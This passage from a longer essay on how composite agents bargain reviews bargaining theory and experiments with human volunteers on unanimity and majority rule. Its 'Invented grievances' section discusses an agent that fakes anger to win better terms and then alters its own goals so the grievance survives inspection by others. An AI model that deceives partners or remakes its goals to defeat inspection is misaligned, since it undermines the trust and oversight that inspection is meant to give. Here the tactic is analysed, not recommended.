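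Anesi and Buisseret proved that, in their longer model, such steps almost certainly end with one member in control, whatever shared rule the group starts from. The proof requires that members care enough about short-run results and can change the rules in every period. It also requires any change to be approved under the current procedure, so a member who gains sole control never has to give it up. A committee could therefore become a single maximiser by adopting one member's preferences, without negotiating the weighted sum that Wentworth and Lorell expected.

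### One consent or several

The paradox and Schelling's argument seem to reach opposite conclusions because they start from different situations. Schelling, Putnam, and Sethi and Yoo begin with a negotiator or a lenient voting rule, then add people whose consent the outsider needs. Harsanyi begins with three people who each have a veto, and lets two of them replace their vetoes with one. The results depend on whether each member's consent is still needed separately or the group counts as a single party.

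Suppose the foundation bargains with a builder over terms x, which are worth x to each trustee and 1 − x to the builder, and everyone gets 0 if there is no deal. If Mara and Jon bargain as separate parties, the Nash solution maximises x²(1 − x), so x is 2/3. If they first merge into one agent that also values the terms at x, it maximises x(1 − x), and x falls to 1/2. The trustees agree completely here, so the difference comes only from how many parties must consent.

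This is a reason for subagents to keep their vetoes when dealing with outsiders, even if they could settle their internal disputes by merging. It is strongest when the outsider knows roughly what each member will accept and has plenty to give. If members hide their thresholds or the surplus is small, each additional veto is more likely to lose the deal. In Anesi and Buisseret's result, members become aggressive because they fear that somebody else will control later offers, so it fits neither case.

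### Invented grievances

If being hard to satisfy wins better terms, an agent may try to become hard to satisfy. Richard Ngo raised this possibility in a discussion of coalitional agency. He imagined an agent that asks for more cake, saying it gets very angry without it. The claim may start as a lie, but if the other side can inspect the agent's goals, the agent has a reason to change itself so that the anger is real.

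For example, suppose two agents are dividing a cake, each wants as much as possible, and the Nash solution gives each half. One then changes its preferences so that any share below 0.6 is worse for it than no deal. The two now split only the remaining 0.4 equally, so the altered agent gets 0.8. Even by its original preferences, it has gained 0.3. If the other agent makes the same change, no division gives both of them 0.6, and they get nothing, as in Schelling's case of the crossed letters.

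A composite agent could keep its existing parts unchanged and add a hard-line subagent with a veto. Similarly, a foundation might appoint a trustee who refuses any building without a garden.

Inspecting an agent's current goals makes this problem worse. Secure joint construction would prove that the replacement agent really gets angry without cake, and so would provide the visible commitment that Schelling's buyer had to create with a bet.

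The agents could instead bargain based on each other's original goals, but Ngo doubted that they could reliably discover those goals. An agent's behaviour when it was less intelligent may help, but it is hard to tell a sincere change of mind from better concealment. He added that if the agents could solve this problem, they wouldn't need the construction method.

One reader hoped that agents would agree to reveal their inner workings to each other, and compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off a warning radar, a spy could report that no attack was under way. With such openness, an agent would gain nothing by faking a grievance. But an agent that had already altered itself so that its grievance was real would pass the inspection, unless the inspection covered its history.

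### Goals that outsiders can read

The same reader feared that agents with clear utility functions would merge easily and outcompete everyone else. Humans and AIs that share human values might then rush to simplify their goals before they understood them. Ngo first doubted that such agents would be competitive, but then thought of companies, whose goal of maximising shareholder value is fairly simple and helps them raise money and merge. He also mentioned royal marriages, such as the one that united Spain. They worked because the interests of a country had been reduced to those of its rulers, which were much easier to combine.

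Ngo concluded that legibility, meaning how readily others can tell what an agent wants, makes merging easy. An agent can have legible goals without being an expected utility maximiser, and a maximiser's goals can be illegible, for instance if its utility function is buried in a neural network.

He gave some reasons to think agents can resist the pressure to simplify. Few existing agents want simpler goals, so they have a shared interest in limiting this kind of competition. Powerful agents might also keep spending some resources on the values of their weaker ancestors, to reduce conflict between generations. He added that the universe is large enough to leave much room for deals that benefit everyone. Another reader gave little weight to this last argument, because an agent that always values twice the resources twice as highly never has enough. That reader found more hope in the possibility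 that keeping complex goals puts an agent at very little disadvantage.

Ngo's political example was a small council that decides how the world handles artificial general intelligence. A dictator could accept a seat and bring the whole country in. A democracy would find joining harder, because its citizens might not want their current leader to gain that much power. Even if they wanted the seat, they would have to agree on who should hold it.

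Schelling also thought a democratic government could use public opinion to make its position visibly final, which a totalitarian government may be less able to do. The democracy may therefore get better terms once it is negotiating, but it will have more trouble agreeing to negotiate. If the council needs only some countries to join, it can fill its seats with dictators before the democracies have decided.

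## Experiments on groups that bargain under unanimity and majority rule

Schelling's argument works only if the outsider notices a committee's vetoes and responds to them. Economists and psychologists have tested whether outsiders do so by having paid volunteers, mostly students, bargain over small sums of money.

Many of these tests use the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders often reject offers well below that, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

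### Groups against individuals

Bornstein and Yaniv (1998), in *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, ran the game with 160 male students in Israel. Some played one against one for 50 shekels, about $17 at the time. The others played three against three for 150 shekels and split their group's winnings equally, so each person had as much at stake as an individual player. Each group had up to ten minutes to reach a decision face to face.

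Groups demanded more than individuals. In one experiment, groups demanded 60.8 per cent on average and individuals 51.4 per cent. In a repeat that hid the players' choices from the experimenters, the averages were 66.6 and 56.4 per cent. Groups also seemed willing to accept less. Three groups faced a demand for 80 per cent and accepted it, while the only individual who faced one refused.

Bornstein and Yaniv concluded that groups play more "rationally", perhaps because discussion makes the proposer's advantage clear to everyone. They also mentioned that proposing groups might expect to need the consent of only a majority of the other group. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because groups always played groups and each chose its own way of deciding. Only two of the 40 offers were rejected, so the experiment also provides little evidence about what a group would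 refuse.

When groups set their own procedure, it is hard to predict which member will prevail. In an earlier ultimatum experiment by Robert and Carnevale, proposing groups tended to follow their most competitive member, but Cason and Mui found that generous members dominated when a group only decided how much to give away.

### Unanimity to accept and unanimity to reject

Elbittar, Gomberg and Sour (2011), in *Group Decision-Making and Voting in Ultimatum Bargaining*, imposed a voting rule on the responders. They compared one-on-one games with games between groups of three, with 82 to 90 students in Mexico City for each version. Two groups bargained over 100 points, worth 780 pesos (about $68) in total. The computer randomly chose one proposer's offer and sent it to the responders, who voted without talking or knowing who else was in their group. Everyone played ten rounds in changing groups,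 and one round, drawn at random, determined their pay.

"Unanimity" in this game can mean either that all three responders must accept an offer for it to pass or that all three must reject it for it to fail. In the first case, each responder has a veto, as in a veto committee, so the proposer has to satisfy the most demanding one. In the second, any one responder can force the group to take the offer, so the proposer needs to satisfy only the most lenient. Suppose each responder independently votes against an offer with probability 1/4. The offer then fails 58 per cent of the time if all must accept, but less than 2 per cent of the time if all must reject.

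| Responders' rule | Chance of failure if each votes no with probability 1/4 | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 25% | 40 | 15% |
| All three must accept | 58% | 44 | 29% |
| Majority | 16% | 40 | 18% |
| All three must reject | 2% | 38 | At most 10% |

(For the last rule, Elbittar and colleagues give a rejection rate of 15 per cent. But they count nine group rejections of offers between 45 and 49 points, where only three responders voted no. Three votes can produce at most one rejection under this rule, which lowers the rate to 10 per cent or less.)

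Elbittar and colleagues found no significant difference between the rules in how individuals voted on an offer of a given size, but the rule changed the effect of each vote. When all three responders had to accept, 15 per cent of individual votes were against, and these blocked 29 per cent of the offers. Nine responders voted against offers of 45 to 49 points, and each blocked a different offer.

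Proposers reacted slightly to the rule. They offered about 3.7 points more to a group whose members all had to accept than to a single responder, a difference that is significant at the 5 per cent level only if we leave out three proposers who had misunderstood the instructions. When an offer failed only if all three members rejected it, offers began at about the same level as in the one-on-one game and then fell faster over the ten rounds, which suggests that proposers had to learn how safe a low offer was. Grosskopf had earlier found similar learning under this rule. Messick and colleagues, whose subjects played only once, found that proposers ignored the rule altogether.

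For majority rule, the model predicts that proposers who would accept more than a one-in-four risk of rejection by an individual will offer a group more than they offer an individual, and that more cautious proposers will offer a group less. Twenty-four proposers played both games to test this. On the fitted line, proposers who offered individuals 30 points on average offered majority groups about 37, and those who offered individuals 50 offered groups about 47. This fits the prediction, but the gap between high and low offers would narrow somewhat by chance, because people with unusually high or low averages in one game tend to be closer to the middle in another.

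### Whether the veto paid

We estimate from the reported averages that a responder earned about 33 points per round when all three had to accept, slightly less than the roughly 35 that a single responder earned. The proposer's average fell from about 49 to 38. Responders with vetoes therefore got better offers, but so many more deals failed that they earned no more overall. Earnings may understate what the vetoes were worth to them, however, because someone who votes down a low offer presumably prefers getting nothing to accepting it.

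The responders would have done much better if proposers had reacted more strongly. No group with vetoes turned down an even split, so proposers who offered one always earned 50 points. Groups with vetoes rejected offers of 40 to 44 points 30 per cent of the time, so these offers earned the proposer about 41 points on average. Single responders rejected the same offers 7 per cent of the time, and the proposer earned about 54.

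### Vetoes among people who divide the money themselves

A committee also has to divide its gains among its members. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, studied this with 48 students in Oxford, who played in groups of three with no outsider and no talking. Each group voted on a randomly chosen proposal for dividing £20. If the proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10 per cent and the group tried again. A proposal needed two votes under majority rule, including the proposer's own, and all three under unanimity.

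In the first round, 87 per cent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. Some difference would arise even if people voted the same way under both rules, because three votes are harder to get than two. But unanimity also made individuals tougher. When offered 30 or 31 per cent of the money, roughly what they should accept in theory, they refused 64 per cent of the time under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. There was no difference for larger offers.

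Elbittar and colleagues' responders didn't become tougher in this way, probably because rejecting an offer ended their game. In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, refusing led to another proposal. Under unanimity, people could count on a share in that proposal too, while under majority rule the next proposer might leave them out. Miller and Vanberg favoured this explanation but had only 22 cases to check it with. Under unanimity, people who rejected an average offer of 28 per cent were offered an average of 32 per cent in the next round. If the 32 per cent is a share of the reduced sum, their average offer rose only from £5.60 to £5.76.

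The vetoes did protect people from being left out. In the last ten games under majority rule, more than three quarters of proposals gave one person nothing, while under unanimity almost every proposal gave everyone at least 30 per cent. Kagel and colleagues had earlier given a veto to just one member of a group of three. That member got a larger share, and the group took longer to agree.

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule, but that the extra delay from unanimity was no greater in large groups than in small ones.

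### Talking before the vote

The groups in which these delays occurred could not communicate. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, allowed some groups to do so. Their subjects were 155 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who divided 250 tokens, worth $5, in groups of five. Every proposal needed all five votes, and each failed proposal reduced the sum by 20 per cent. In half of the sessions, members could send typed messages to the whole group or to chosen members before the proposer made an offer.

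The table compares the last five of the 15 games, when the players had experience.

| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| First proposals that failed | 44% | 7% |
| Share of the original money the group kept | 85% | 99% |
| First proposals that split the money equally | 7.5% | 88% |
| Proposer's average demand, in tokens | 68 | 51 |

In the first game, delays were rare with or without messages. Players who couldn't talk became worse at agreeing as they gained experience, mainly because proposers stopped offering equal shares and started asking for more.

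Most of the messages went to the whole group. In the last five games, 80 per cent of the conversations about the game included appeals to fairness, and in 21 per cent someone argued for their own share. Messages had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment by Agranov and Tergiman with the same design but majority rule. There, members used private messages to compete for a place in the winning coalition, so the proposer could get their votes by offering them smaller shares.

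Participants in these experiments could send messages without penalty. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Groups talked longer under unanimity than under majority rule, so unanimity can cause delay before the vote as well as after it.

### Unequal fallbacks

All five members of Agranov and Tergiman's groups were in the same position, so an equal split was an obvious agreement. An equal split is much less attractive to someone who can do better without a deal.

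Experimenters in Bilbao put 240 students in this situation. Each group of three divided 100 tokens, worth €30. After each failed proposal, there was a one-in-three chance that the talks would end, leaving each member with a known fallback. The fallbacks always added up to 60 tokens, so every group could gain 40 by agreeing. The table shows the percentage of first proposals that passed.

| Members' fallbacks | Majority rule | Unanimity |
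|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 77% | 46% |
| 0, 20, 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 0, 0, 60 | 79% | 38% |

Unequal fallbacks made agreement harder under unanimity but made little difference under majority rule. If later proposals passed at the same rates as first ones, groups with fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40 would eventually agree 91 per cent of the time under majority rule and 56 per cent under unanimity.

In theory, a good fallback helps a member under unanimity, because the others must offer that member enough to agree, but hurts under majority rule, because they can seek the vote of someone who will accept less. Under unanimity, proposers did offer more to members with better fallbacks, but they offered members with a fallback of 60 tokens an average of 51, less than those members would get if the talks broke down. When proposers offered such a member exactly 60 and split the remaining 40 equally with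 the third member, the proposal passed only 62 per cent of the time.

A veto committee can easily have the same problem. If Jon is fairly content with the foundation's current plan and Mara isn't, a builder who offers them both the same gain may think the offer is generous, while Jon sees it as no better than what he has.

### Private fallbacks and a second offer

Members of the Bilbao groups knew one another's fallbacks. In *Legislative bargaining with private information*, Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) kept fallbacks secret and had a single proposer try to buy votes from two responders, which is closer to an outsider bargaining with a committee. The proposer needs both votes under unanimity and one under majority rule. If the first offer fails, either the talks break down or the proposer makes a second offer.

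The second offer gives a responder with a veto a reason to bluff. By rejecting the first offer, they can suggest that their fallback is high and so get a better price. Under majority rule, a responder who votes no risks losing the deal to the other responder. The experiment confirmed that responders used their votes to signal in this way. In our earlier model of three members with secret thresholds, the outsider made only one offer, so members had no reason to bluff. When outsiders can come back with a better offer, that model probably understates both how much vetoes raise the price and how often they delay a deal.

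### When delay is useful

In all these experiments, delay is a loss, but sometimes a group should wait. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman studied groups whose surplus might grow if they put off agreement. In theory, majority rule can lead such groups to settle too early because members fear that a later coalition will exclude them, a fear they don't have under unanimity.

For example, suppose three people can divide 90 tokens today or 120 tomorrow, and each has an equal chance of being tomorrow's proposer. If they wait, each gets 40 on average. Under majority rule, today's proposer can offer one other person 40, keep 50 and leave the third with nothing, so the group settles for 90. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to offer each of the others 40 and keep only 10, so the proposer prefers to wait.

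Agranov and colleagues found strong support for this prediction in the laboratory. Vetoes can therefore save a group money when a better opportunity is coming. This matters for a committee that deals with a series of builders, although its members would need to know roughly what to expect from the next builder.

### From paid volunteers to subagents

In the ultimatum experiments, everyone on the same side got the same amount from a deal, so they all ranked a 45-point offer above a 40-point one and disagreed only about when an offer was too low to accept. Our model of three members with private thresholds made the same assumption, so these experiments are a fair test of the model. But no group in them faced a choice like the foundation's, where the members rank the options differently and the outsider has to find out which combination both will accept.

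Members had opposed interests when they divided the money, but they could always compensate one another token for token, and they could settle on an equal split when their fallbacks were equal. Subagents may have no common currency for compensating one another or splitting equally. Agranov and Tergiman's messages worked mostly by reminding people of a standard of fairness they already shared, so being free to talk might help subagents much less.

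The volunteers also met new partners in every game, whereas subagents may have to bargain with the same partners permanently. Repeated bargaining could make a subagent's promises more believable, since the others can punish it later for breaking them. It could also give each subagent more reason to build a reputation for toughness.

The experiments used only human volunteers, so they do not provide deal rates or shares for negotiating teams of language models. The results also reflect human attitudes to fairness. Many rejected offers would have left every responder richer, so the vetoes often expressed a dislike of unequal treatment. A subagent that cares only about mushrooms would have no such dislike, and an outsider could get its consent by offering a very small improvement.

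In an experiment closer to the theory, the experimenters would pay one responder for clinics and another for libraries, forbid them to share their earnings, and let an outsider offer packages of both. They could give each responder a veto in some sessions and decide by a fixed weighted sum of the responders' payoffs in others. They could also run the sweetening test on the group.
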